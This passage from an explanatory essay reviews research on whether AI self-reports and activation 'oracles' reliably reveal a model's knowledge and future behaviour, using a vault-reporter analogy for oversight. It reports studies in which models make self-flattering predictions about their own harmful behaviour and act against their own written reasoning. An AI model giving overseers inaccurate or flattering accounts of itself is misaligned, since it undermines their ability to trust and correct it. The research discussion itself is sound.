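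The oracle could not have worked out the food from the sentence, so its above-chance accuracy must come from what the other model had learned. But the low scores don't show how much of that knowledge the oracles missed, because the form of the question affected even the models that had learned the facts. Those models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly, but did little better than chance when the researchers turned the same questions into yes-or-no ones.

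Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists vagueness as a problem, and warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activity and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested a similar concern by giving the reporter only the original input, without the activity. On some tasks the reporter did just as well. A vault's reporter could likewise pass a test by answering from the footage.

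### Whether a model's self-report is about itself

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied a similar control to what models say about their own future behaviour. They tested nine models on nine evaluations, running three of the models both with and without extra reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates.

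When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions barely tracked their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Showing a model the exact questions raised this to 0.24. But asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and averaging what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. The models seemed to be drawing on a general theory of how AI systems behave. Asking about "you" mainly made the predictions more flattering, lowering predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general.

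This is compatible with the results on risk-seeking models and introspection adapters. Those experiments gave a model one strong, unusual tendency and asked the model to name it, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked how ordinary tendencies vary from one situation to another. The second task is closer to what overseers need when they ask an agent how it will behave in conditions they haven't tested.

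Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting their behaviour on the kind of question they had trained on, but the improvement did not carry over broadly. The training also changed the behaviour, so a model might describe what it used to do. The researchers suggest that how often a model does something across many situations exists only as the policy in its weights, and that no single run of the network represents it. If so, training could only add a "declarative lookup", a stored answer separate from whatever produces the behaviour. Training would then have created this knowledge, and its mistakes would not match the policy's.

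### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Even a correct statement based on the agent's own calculations may have little influence on what it does. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 27B choose repeatedly between buttons with different average payouts. They told it to use a standard algorithm that scores each button, with a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried, and to write out its working before each choice.

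The model's written reasoning identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. Similarly, Ryle's stupid chess player can recite the maxims but does not play by them.

Schmied and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning narrows this gap, although they fine-tuned only the smaller 2B and 9B versions. Such training reinforces reasoning that leads to high-reward actions. It doesn't directly encourage a model to mention consequences that don't affect the reward, which are the ones the vault's owners are worried about.

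The vault's reports and actions could differ in the same way. If the vault's reporter correctly reported that the panel was hiding a theft, the owners could move the panel themselves, but they could not count on the network to move it.
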